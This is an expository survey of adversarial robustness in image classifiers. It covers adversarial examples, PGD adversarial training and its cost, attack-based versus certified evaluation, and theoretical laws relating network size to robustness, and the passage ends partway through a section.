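# Network complexity, training effort and the limits of assured robustness

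## What robustness, network complexity, training effort and assurance mean

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on a collection of examples. Accuracy on new examples measures how well the network handles ordinary inputs. Robustness is stricter, because the answer must stay right when the input changes within stated limits, even if an adversary picks the change. A classifier that labels 95% of ordinary photographs correctly can fail on nearly all of them after alterations too small to see. Researchers have tried to close that gap by changing the network (making it larger or using other kinds of layer) and by changing the training (more examples, harder examples, more computation). It is often unclear which of the two produced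 a given result and how robust the resulting network is.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found a hard-to-see change that worked for every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of the answers right. Many of the altered images also misled networks with other numbers of layers or other training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a simple method can also find such changes. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether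 brightening or darkening each pixel raises the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. After a single step of 0.25, a digit classifier that was good for its time misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

Before testing or proving robustness, researchers must specify the perturbation set, which is the set of changes to an input that the robustness claim covers. Most work on images uses one of two kinds. The ℓ∞ set allows all pixels to change at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 set limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to r, so a large change to a few pixels can count as much as a small change to many. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are ε = 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image) or r = 0.5. For MNIST, a collection of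 handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, ε is usually 0.3.

These sets are crude approximations of the changes that ought not to matter. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel preserves its content but changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a claim about the ℓ∞ set does not cover the shifted photograph.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Many papers use the term more loosely, for accuracy under one attack with a fixed number of steps, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this figure depends heavily on how the attack is configured. This looser measure is better called attack-tested accuracy, since an attack can fail to find a change that causes a misclassification.

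### One line for a linear model, and none for a network

For one kind of model, robustness is easy to compute exactly. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score w·x + b. Suppose the score is positive, and rightly so. A change δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … and, since no pixel may move by more than ε, no term in that sum can fall below −ε|wᵢ|. All the terms reach their floor together if each pixel moves by ε against the sign of its weight. The worst change therefore lowers the score by exactly

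ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and the answer is robust if and only if the score exceeds that amount.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 784 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.784. An image with a score of 0.9 is therefore safe, but one with a score of 0.7 is not. (A pixel that is already fully black or white cannot move further in that direction, so the formula may overstate the true loss but never understates it.) If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the terms cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.028, a twenty-eighth of the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues had seen much the same contrast between random noise and changes found by search. The gap widens with the number of pixels, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues argued that high dimension and linear behaviour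 are enough to produce adversarial examples. Their own linear classifier, which told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%, reached 99% error at ε = 0.25.

Training such a model for robustness is just as simple. If the labels y are +1 and −1, the worst-case loss for an image is log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b))), and ordinary training can minimise this expression without searching for altered images.

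The formula no longer works once a network stacks layers with nonlinear units between them. A common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with a single input x, two such units, and the score 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and let x = 0 with ε = 0.5. The first unit lowers the score most at x = 0.5 and the second at x = −0.5. No single change achieves both, so the lowest score is 0.5. A calculation that assumes the worst case for each unit separately and adds the reductions gives 0 instead. This is a safe lower bound, but it is too low to prove that the score stays above 0.25, which it does. A search that starts at exactly x = 0 and follows the slope never moves, because standard software computes the slope there as zero.

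Each ReLU is either on or off. While the on/off pattern stays fixed, the network is linear and the one-line formula applies, but the pattern varies within the perturbation set. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Most of them cannot occur near a given image, but finding out which ones can takes a lot of computation, even for networks as small as those proposed for aircraft collision avoidance. In practice, people either search for a bad change, knowing they may miss one, or compute a safe bound that may be too loose.

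### Adversarial training and what it costs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the search inside the training. They looked for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the perturbation set and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. The inner part picks, for each training image x, the permitted change that hurts most. E averages the result over the images, and the outer part adjusts the weights to bring that average down. If the true value came close to zero, hardly any permitted change could fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to find it.

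The difficulty sits in the inner maximum, which nobody can compute with certainty for a network of useful size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ set one step reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

and the whole attack goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss at the current point, then backward to get the gradient ∇L, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel grew brighter.
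3. Keep only the signs, and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π: set any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times. The training step then updates the weights on the altered image.

For an ℓ2 set, the attack follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change back to length r if it exceeds r. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used typical CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. A pixel can cross the whole permitted range in eight steps, so ten leave a little room for changes of direction.

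To test whether PGD is a good enough stand-in for the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose originally claimed accuracy of 47.0% fell to 44.0% under a later, stronger set of attacks. It has often failed badly for networks that other people built on different principles.

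An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each step of PGD also takes one of each. Croce and Hein (2020) give this count for their refined version of the attack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. K attack steps thus add K forward and K backward passes, so with K = 10 a training step takes roughly 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

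Bartoldson and colleagues put the multiple at 9 for the same ten steps, counting in units of one forward pass. The backward pass of ordinary training takes about two units, because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers, so an ordinary step takes 3. An attack step needs the gradient for the image only, so its backward pass takes about 1 unit, the whole step takes 2, and ten steps take 20. Their loss, TRADES, compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one. This adds 7 units: one extra forward pass during the attack, two more to compute the loss, and a backward pass of double size, which takes 4. The total is 27, and 27/3 is 9. Counted the same way, the plain objective of Mądry and colleagues would take 20 + 3 = 23 units, a multiple of just under 8. Published multiples for "ten-step adversarial training" can thus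 range from about 8 to 11 for the same attack.

All of them multiply the training effort for any given network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the gap to ordinary training is even wider if robustness also requires a larger network.

### Measuring the network and measuring the training

"Complexity" can refer to several properties of a network, including its number of parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers), its depth (the number of layers) and its width (the number of units, or channels, in each layer). The number of parameters is the figure usually quoted, but depth and width affect it differently. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight versions of one design, the WideResNet. The version with depth 28 and width factor 4 has 6 million parameters. Raising the depth to 82 gives 20 million, while keeping the depth at 28 and tripling the width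 gives 53 million. A claim that "larger networks are more robust" should therefore specify which of these properties increased.

Networks also differ in ways that the parameter count does not measure. Their layers may be convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image, or attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image to one another, and their nonlinear units may differ.

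The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. It depends on the trained function, not just the architecture, so two networks of identical form can have very different constants. For the linear score above, the constant is the sum of the absolute weights, 7.84, if the size of an input change is measured by the largest change to any pixel. A small constant does not by itself prove that a classifier is robust, because multiplying all its scores by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any decision. Robustness depends on the margin by which the right class leads, compared with how fast that margin can shrink as the input changes.

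Training effort also has several components: the number of distinct examples, the number of passes over them, the number of attack steps per example, and the total computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. One pass over 100 million synthetic images takes as many updates as 2,000 passes over those 50,000, but no image is repeated. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their strongest model on 300 million distinct synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ FLOPs.

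FLOPs are convenient because they put everything on one scale, but this can also make comparisons misleading. With the 27-unit training step, the total is about 27 × (FLOPs in one forward pass) × (number of images processed), and the FLOPs in a forward pass depend on the network. If two networks of different sizes train on the same images for the same number of passes, the larger one uses more computation, and if they get equal computation, the smaller one processes more images. Which comparison is fair depends on what is scarce. Scaling laws for CIFAR-10 are attempts to quantify this trade-off.

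Experiments often change network complexity and training effort at the same time. Goodfellow and colleagues added fast-gradient examples to the training and also widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In control runs that used random noise in place of the attack, the error stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%. The training is therefore the likelier cause of the drop, though how much the width contributed remains unclear.

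### Attack tests, proofs and sampling

Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, so researchers bound it. An attack test counts the images on which an attack found no error. Every error the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so attack-tested accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which somebody has proved that no change in the perturbation set alters the correct answer. The program that produces these proofs is called a verifier. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but may fail to prove something true, as in the two-unit example above. If it is sound, it never proves anything false.

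For one MNIST network, the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks and the lower bound from proof nearly meet. Its developers' own attack test gave 96.38% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered this to 93.96%, so the developers' figure was at least 2.4 points too high. A proof covers 93.32%, which leaves a gap of 64 images if both results refer to the full test set of 10,000. Bounds this close are rare, and for larger images and networks the proven figure is often far below the one from attacks.

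A robustness proof covers only the stated perturbation set. It is about the network as a mathematical function, so it may not hold for the network as run on a computer, which rounds numbers.

A statistical certificate is based on sampling. In the usual method, randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and takes a vote. A clear enough majority implies that the vote cannot change within a certain radius. But the system only estimates the majority from a sample, so the certificate has a small, stated probability of being false. If that probability is 0.1% per image, about ten of 10,000 certificates could be false. Randomized smoothing works on networks that verifiers cannot handle, but it takes extra computation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that the certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people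 already fail to notice.

### Defences that passed their own tests

Testing a network with attacks can greatly overestimate its robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that attacks like PGD follow. Some inserted a step that has no usable slope, some randomised the input, and some ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The network's errors remained, but the gradient no longer led attacks to them. The researchers used a smooth substitute for the broken step, or averaged over many random draws, and overcame six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training. The paper also explains that the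 attacker has the advantage because one successful attack is enough, while the defender must show that none exists.

Croce and Hein tried to make testing less dependent on the skill and goodwill of the tester. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune, and an image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard loss, but very large scores can make its gradient round to zero, so the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, the version with the standard loss left 79.7% accuracy and the other left 41.2%. The third attack looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradient. On 49 published models, AutoAttack found accuracy more than 10 points below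 the claimed figure for 13 and more than 30 points below for eight.

One of those eight bears directly on architecture. Its designers replaced the usual nonlinear unit with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, and they reported 52.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. The two versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, the third attack found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%. The four together reduced it to 18.5%. The new layer had mostly made the network harder to test, because Square Attack ignores the gradient and should not beat attacks that use it unless the gradient is misleading.

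AutoAttack is still the accepted common test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) draws its 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that relies on it. But Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, nearly all of which their own developers had already tested with adapted attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. There is no reliable checklist either. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as random sampling that succeeds where PGD fails, and others began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that the gradients were sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues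 (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case.

A more recent example shows how much the last stage of testing can matter. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers, without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network and tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy, and plain PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then attacked a copy of the network that combined predictions with a simple average instead of the defence's unusual rule, and tested the altered images on the original, which left 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random draws lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered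 it to 11.3%. All of these figures are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy on those images, and 61.8% was a very loose one.

The attackers had also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, a bug let the changes to the images grow to ten times the permitted size. The inventor of the defence found the bug. For the corrected PGD attack, the attackers saved the altered images to disk and used a separate script to check them against the original defence and data.

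## Handwritten digits: how large a network must be to be trained robustly

Adversarial training can fail even when its built-in attack works well, because the network may be too small to fit the altered images. Mądry and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper. They reasoned that a straight line may separate two classes of points, but once every point grows into a small square (the ℓ∞ perturbation set around it), squares from both classes can cross the line. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, so a network needs more units to represent it.

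### Digit networks of growing size

Their smallest MNIST network had a convolutional layer with 2 filters, another with 4, and a layer of 64 ordinary units. After each convolution, a pooling step kept only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. They kept doubling the numbers of filters and units, up to 16 times the starting size. They trained each network on ordinary digits, digits altered by one fast-gradient step, or digits altered by PGD, with ε = 0.3 for both attacks.

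Doubling the scale roughly quadruples the number of weights. If the convolutions preserve the image size, the two pooling steps shrink a digit from 28 × 28 to 7 × 7, so each of the 64 units receives 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 inputs. This layer therefore has 12,544 weights, nearly all of the network's total. At scale s the count is about 12,544 × s², or 200,000 at scale 4 and 3.2 million at scale 16.

The small networks could learn to recognise ordinary digits, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image, which is right about 10% of the time with ten digits. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read the PGD training results off the published chart. Accuracy under attack jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters (scale 4) and reaches about 95% at around 3 × 10⁶.

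A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, because changing the image has no effect on it. If it assigns each digit a probability of one tenth, its loss is ln 10, about 2.30, on every image, altered or not. A small network that classifies ordinary digits correctly but is confidently wrong about altered ones can have a much higher loss, so training pushes it back towards the constant answer. Mądry and colleagues likewise concluded that a small network must give up ordinary accuracy to gain any robustness.

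The 95% figure is accuracy measured under attack and is probably too high. The paper's main digit network, which has the same layer sizes as scale 16 (32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units), classified 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and to 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters for a jump of 80 points. A more serious limitation is that the experiment varied network size but used only one training procedure. It showed that PGD training fails on small networks, but small robust networks may exist that this training does not find.

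### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust digit network and found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so a unit that computes max(0, x − 0.3) still returns 0. A white pixel cannot fall below 0.7, so the unit returns at least 0.4. The first layer therefore removes much of the attack.

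A programmer could put such a threshold in front of the smallest network by hand. An attacker could still exploit grey pixels, but the network would mostly receive ordinary black and white digits, which it can learn to classify. It is therefore plausible that far fewer than 200,000 weights would be enough, and that the jump at scale 4 partly reflects how hard it is to learn the threshold through training.

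Thresholding also explains why the robustness is so narrow. Accuracy drops sharply once ε goes slightly above 0.3, and Mądry and colleagues suggest that the thresholds are tuned to exactly that value. Against ℓ2 changes, PGD found hardly any errors even at length 4.5, which is enough to change which digit a person would see. In the later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that hide the gradient, because an attack that uses only the network's answers found many more errors. They had counted it as real resistance in an earlier version. Even under the second attack, the network did better than one with ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) lists other simple changes that expose weaknesses in this defence, including adding a constant to all pixels, rotating the digit by 20 degrees before the attack, and flipping five pixels.

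The size a network needs may also depend on ε. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the same architecture with ε from 0.1 to 1.0 failed for every value above 0.3. Above 0.5, no network of any size could succeed, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Between 0.3 and 0.5, a larger network might have helped, but the experiment did not test one.

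### A narrow and a wide network on CIFAR-10

For colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues compared two versions of a ResNet, a convolutional network in which some connections skip layers. The wide version has ten times as many filters in most layers. Since a convolution has weights for every pair of incoming and outgoing filters, this multiplies the number of weights by roughly 100. The limit was ε = 8/255. The last column gives the average loss on the kind of images used for training.

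| Training | Network | Ordinary images | Fast-gradient step | PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| Fast-gradient | narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| Fast-gradient | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

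Most of the robustness here came from the training. PGD training raised the narrow network's accuracy against PGD from 0.8% to 43.7%, and a hundredfold increase in the number of weights added only 2.1 percentage points. Greater size did not make up for training on a weaker attack, since both networks trained on fast-gradient examples had 0% accuracy against PGD. They classified fast-gradient images better than ordinary ones, which suggests that they had learned to recognise traces of that attack.

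Extra width raised ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points under PGD training and made the training loss about 50 times smaller. The wide network fitted the altered training images almost perfectly but still misclassified more than half of the altered test images. The narrow digit networks could not even fit the training set.

The ordinary-training rows show a small benefit from size alone. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) looked for the same effect in 26 small convolutional networks with about 10⁴ to 10⁶ parameters. He trained each one five times on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), without adversarial examples. Larger networks generally did better until the gain levelled off, though some were less robust than smaller ones. His main measure averages ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack, so part of the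 gain is better ordinary accuracy. The trend weakened when he divided each network's results by its ordinary accuracy. These results modestly support the idea that size helps, but they do not show how large a network must be for adversarial training to work.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke gave a theoretical reason why robust networks might have to be large. A model with about n parameters (adjustable numbers) can usually fit n training examples, by the old rule of thumb that solving n equations takes n unknowns. Modern networks often have far more. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, fitting the examples with a smooth function takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of dimensions of an input (784 for a digit). By smooth, they mean having a small Lipschitz constant, with changes to the input measured by Euclidean length. The labels are numbers between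 −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the output.

Their theorem has three assumptions.

1. The function comes from a class with p adjustable parameters. The parameters may not be astronomically large, and a small change to them must change the function only slightly. Ordinary neural networks with bounded weights qualify.
2. The inputs follow a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
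3. The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction from x has an average squared error of σ², with σ² above zero.

Suppose a function in the class has an average squared error on the training data of at most σ² − η, for some positive η. It must then have fitted part of the noise, as networks trained to nearly zero error do. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every such function satisfies

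Lip(f) ≥ (η/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

The proof idea is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and the function has to match all of them. A function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, has an average value at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f comes close to that label with probability only about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n examples carry that label, and the examples are independent, so the chance that f matches them all is about exp(−nd/L²).

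Suppose there are N functions to choose from. The chance that at least one fits is at most the sum of their separate chances, N·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². A network has infinitely many possible settings, but rounding each of its p weights to one of 1,000 values might change the function very little. That leaves 1,000ᵖ functions, so log N is about 7p. Therefore p has to be at least of the order of nd/L², or equivalently L has to be at least of the order of √(nd/p).

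MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Without the factor η/σ and the unknown constants, the bound is about 15.3 for 200,000 parameters, 7.7 for 800,000 and 3.8 for 3.2 million. Quadrupling the parameters halves the bound, which reaches 1 at about 47 million parameters. The ratios are more informative than the values, because the constants could change all the values by the same factor.

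The bound is close to the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. For points on a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke constructed a smooth function that fits any labels with only n(d + 1) parameters. It stores every training image and its label, and places a small bump of the matching sign around each image. The function is useless as a classifier, because in high dimensions a new point almost always lies outside all the bumps, where the function returns 0.

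### What training can and cannot change

The bound holds for every function in the class at once, however the weights were found. Under its assumptions, therefore, more passes over the data, a stronger attack or a better optimiser cannot make up for missing parameters. The bound also applies to a network built from layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant. The network's constant stays small by design, so it cannot fit the noisy labels if it has too few parameters.

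Another candidate is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The resulting network belongs to a limited family that depends on the large one, and Bubeck and Sellke extended the proof to cover this case. The lower bound on the small network's constant falls only by a logarithmic factor in the size of the large one, so distillation could get around the bound only if the large network were exponentially large.

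The size requirement need not hold outside these assumptions. Without a limit on the size of the parameters, a single number with enough digits could encode a whole list of functions, and the parameter count would mean nothing. Bubeck and Sellke also built a three-layer example with one adjustable parameter, though its nonlinear units are so strange that they could not write them down explicitly.

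Early stopping is more practical. If training ends when the error reaches the noise level, the function has not fitted the noise and the theorem does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) as confirmation that stopping early helps. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that long adversarial training can keep lowering the loss on altered training images while accuracy on altered test images gets worse.

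The Lipschitz constant also measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A function can be steep where there are no images and quite flat around the images themselves. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The theorem therefore rules out a small network that is smooth everywhere, but it does not directly rule out a small network with high robust accuracy.

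The theorem's implications for the shape of a network are less clear. For a network with D layers, the general bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour depth over width. But D enters only because stacked layers can multiply one another's effect, so the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' magnification factors stays moderate. Bubeck and Sellke left open how best to distribute parameters between depth and width.

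### Predictions for digits and photographs

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiment, in a discussion that they call "highly speculative". If the dimension d is taken to be all 784 pixels, a Lipschitz constant of about 1 would take 47 million parameters, some 15 times as many as the largest network in the experiment had. But real digits vary in a limited number of ways and do not fill the space of all possible images, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that a smaller effective dimension can replace d. Taking it to be between 15 and 150, they predict that a robust network needs at least 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The experiment suggests 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶, and the old rule of one parameter per example would give on the order of 10⁴.

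This is better than the old rule, but it is a weak test that a theory could pass while being wrong in important ways. The predicted range spans a factor of 10, the observed range spans a factor of 15, and there is only one dataset. Bubeck and Sellke cite published estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10, which would lower the prediction to about 6 × 10⁵, inside the observed range.

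Bubeck and Sellke count 1.4 × 10⁷ images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with about 2 × 10⁵ dimensions each. Assuming that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller, they predict that good robust networks need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they may have been too small. But one of the sources they cite for the effective dimension of digits puts ImageNet's at about 40. The number of images times the effective dimension is then about 6 × 10⁸, and the networks of 2021 would already have been large enough. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates may be too low for their purpose, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. The ImageNet prediction is uncertain by a factor of 100 until somebody settles which effective dimension to use.

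The comparison with MNIST is also inexact because the law uses Euclidean length, while the experiment used an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. A Euclidean limit of 8.4 would also let an attacker turn 70 black pixels completely white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law holds for ℓ∞, because their proof needs isoperimetry rather than any particular measure of distance.

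The noise level is also a guess. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke set it at a couple of per cent, roughly the error of a reasonably good ordinary classifier. The theorem makes sense only with some noise, because otherwise the class might already contain a smooth function that fits all the data. The law also relates the Lipschitz constant to the error on training images, while the experiment measured accuracy on altered test images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that good results on altered test images imply both a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, and they list the actual relation among the three as an open problem.

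### Dropping the assumption about the inputs

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) replaced it with the much weaker assumption that all inputs lie within a ball of radius 1, by any common measure of distance. They kept the assumption of label noise, citing an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. Without isoperimetry, a smooth function can vary much more from input to input, and the factor d drops out of the exponent in the proof. This weakens the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from √(nd/p) to √(n/p).

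For a digit network with 200,000 parameters, the weaker bound is √(60,000/200,000), or about 0.55, again ignoring constants, which would hardly constrain the network. Wu and colleagues conclude that about one parameter per example may be enough. They add that, in practice, a model with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can robustly fit ImageNet.

This does not refute Bubeck and Sellke. A weaker lower bound allows for smaller networks but does not show that suitable ones exist. Wu and colleagues also call a large number of parameters necessary but not sufficient. The stronger bound still holds for inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. The remark about ImageNet is a more direct challenge, because it puts the size needed 100 to 10,000 times below Bubeck and Sellke's prediction. Even so, the two claims may concern different properties. Fitting altered training images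 requires the network to behave well only near those images, while the law concerns the steepest point of the network's function over all inputs.

Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any number of parameters. Any function that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of the order of n^(1/d) or more. When enough points lie in a bounded space, some are very close together, and noise will give some of these neighbours different labels. To fit those labels, the function must change quickly between the points.

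They infer that too much data can harm robustness and suggest that using fewer examples, or spreading them out in more dimensions, may help. For images, the effect is negligible if d is the number of pixel values. For MNIST, 60,000^(1/784) is about 1.01. Even the 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, give only 1.006. The bound would matter more if d were the effective dimension instead, since with d = 10, 60,000^(1/10) is about 3.

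More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem of how the law relates to robustness on new inputs. One of their first results follows from a short calculation. Let R be the average squared error on the unaltered training data, and let the attacker change an input by a Euclidean length of at most ρ. The function's output then moves by at most Lρ, so the average error on altered training data is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, no function can have an average error below the noise level σ². The difference between the two is therefore at least

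σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the error on altered training data is at most 0.0225, and the gap is at least 0.0175. A smooth function that fits noise will always look more robust on its training data than on new data, because its training error is misleadingly low. Even the best possible predictor would have an error of 0.04 on new, unaltered data, because the labels there are noisy too.

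More and colleagues also show that, for all smooth functions together, robust errors lead to a lower bound of the same order as before, n^(1/d). For functions with small errors only, the bound also depends on ρ. These results relate smoothness to the gap between training and test data, but they do not include the number of parameters, so they cannot be used to determine how large a network must be to classify new images robustly.

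### New images can require exponentially large networks

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied how large a network must be. They dropped the noise and considered two classes at least 2γ apart, with an attacker who can move an input by less than γ. Yang and colleagues (2020) had already found that real image classes tend to be well separated, often by much more than the usual attack limits.

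A network of moderate size is enough for robustness on the training set alone. Li and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with about N × d weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify N training examples correctly under every change of length less than γ/2. They also proved that some datasets need at least about √(Nd) weights. For N and d similar to MNIST's, these bounds are about 47 million and 7,000, ignoring constants, so they do not determine how large a network must be. The lower bound is much smaller than the one in Bubeck and Sellke's law, partly because the network has no noise to fit and only has to be correct near the training examples, so it can be arbitrarily steep elsewhere.

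For new inputs, a robust classifier certainly exists. If A and B are the two classes, one can compute

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / (distance from x to B + distance from x to A)

and choose A when the result is positive. The Lipschitz constant of this function is at most 1/γ, and no permitted change causes an error. The difficulty is to represent such a function with a network of reasonable size.

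Li and colleagues constructed data for which this is impossible, even though a plane separates the two classes. The points lie on a regular grid in every coordinate except the last, which is very slightly above or below 1/2 depending on the point's class. The last coordinate is therefore enough to classify a point, and a fast algorithm can learn to do so from a number of examples proportional to d.

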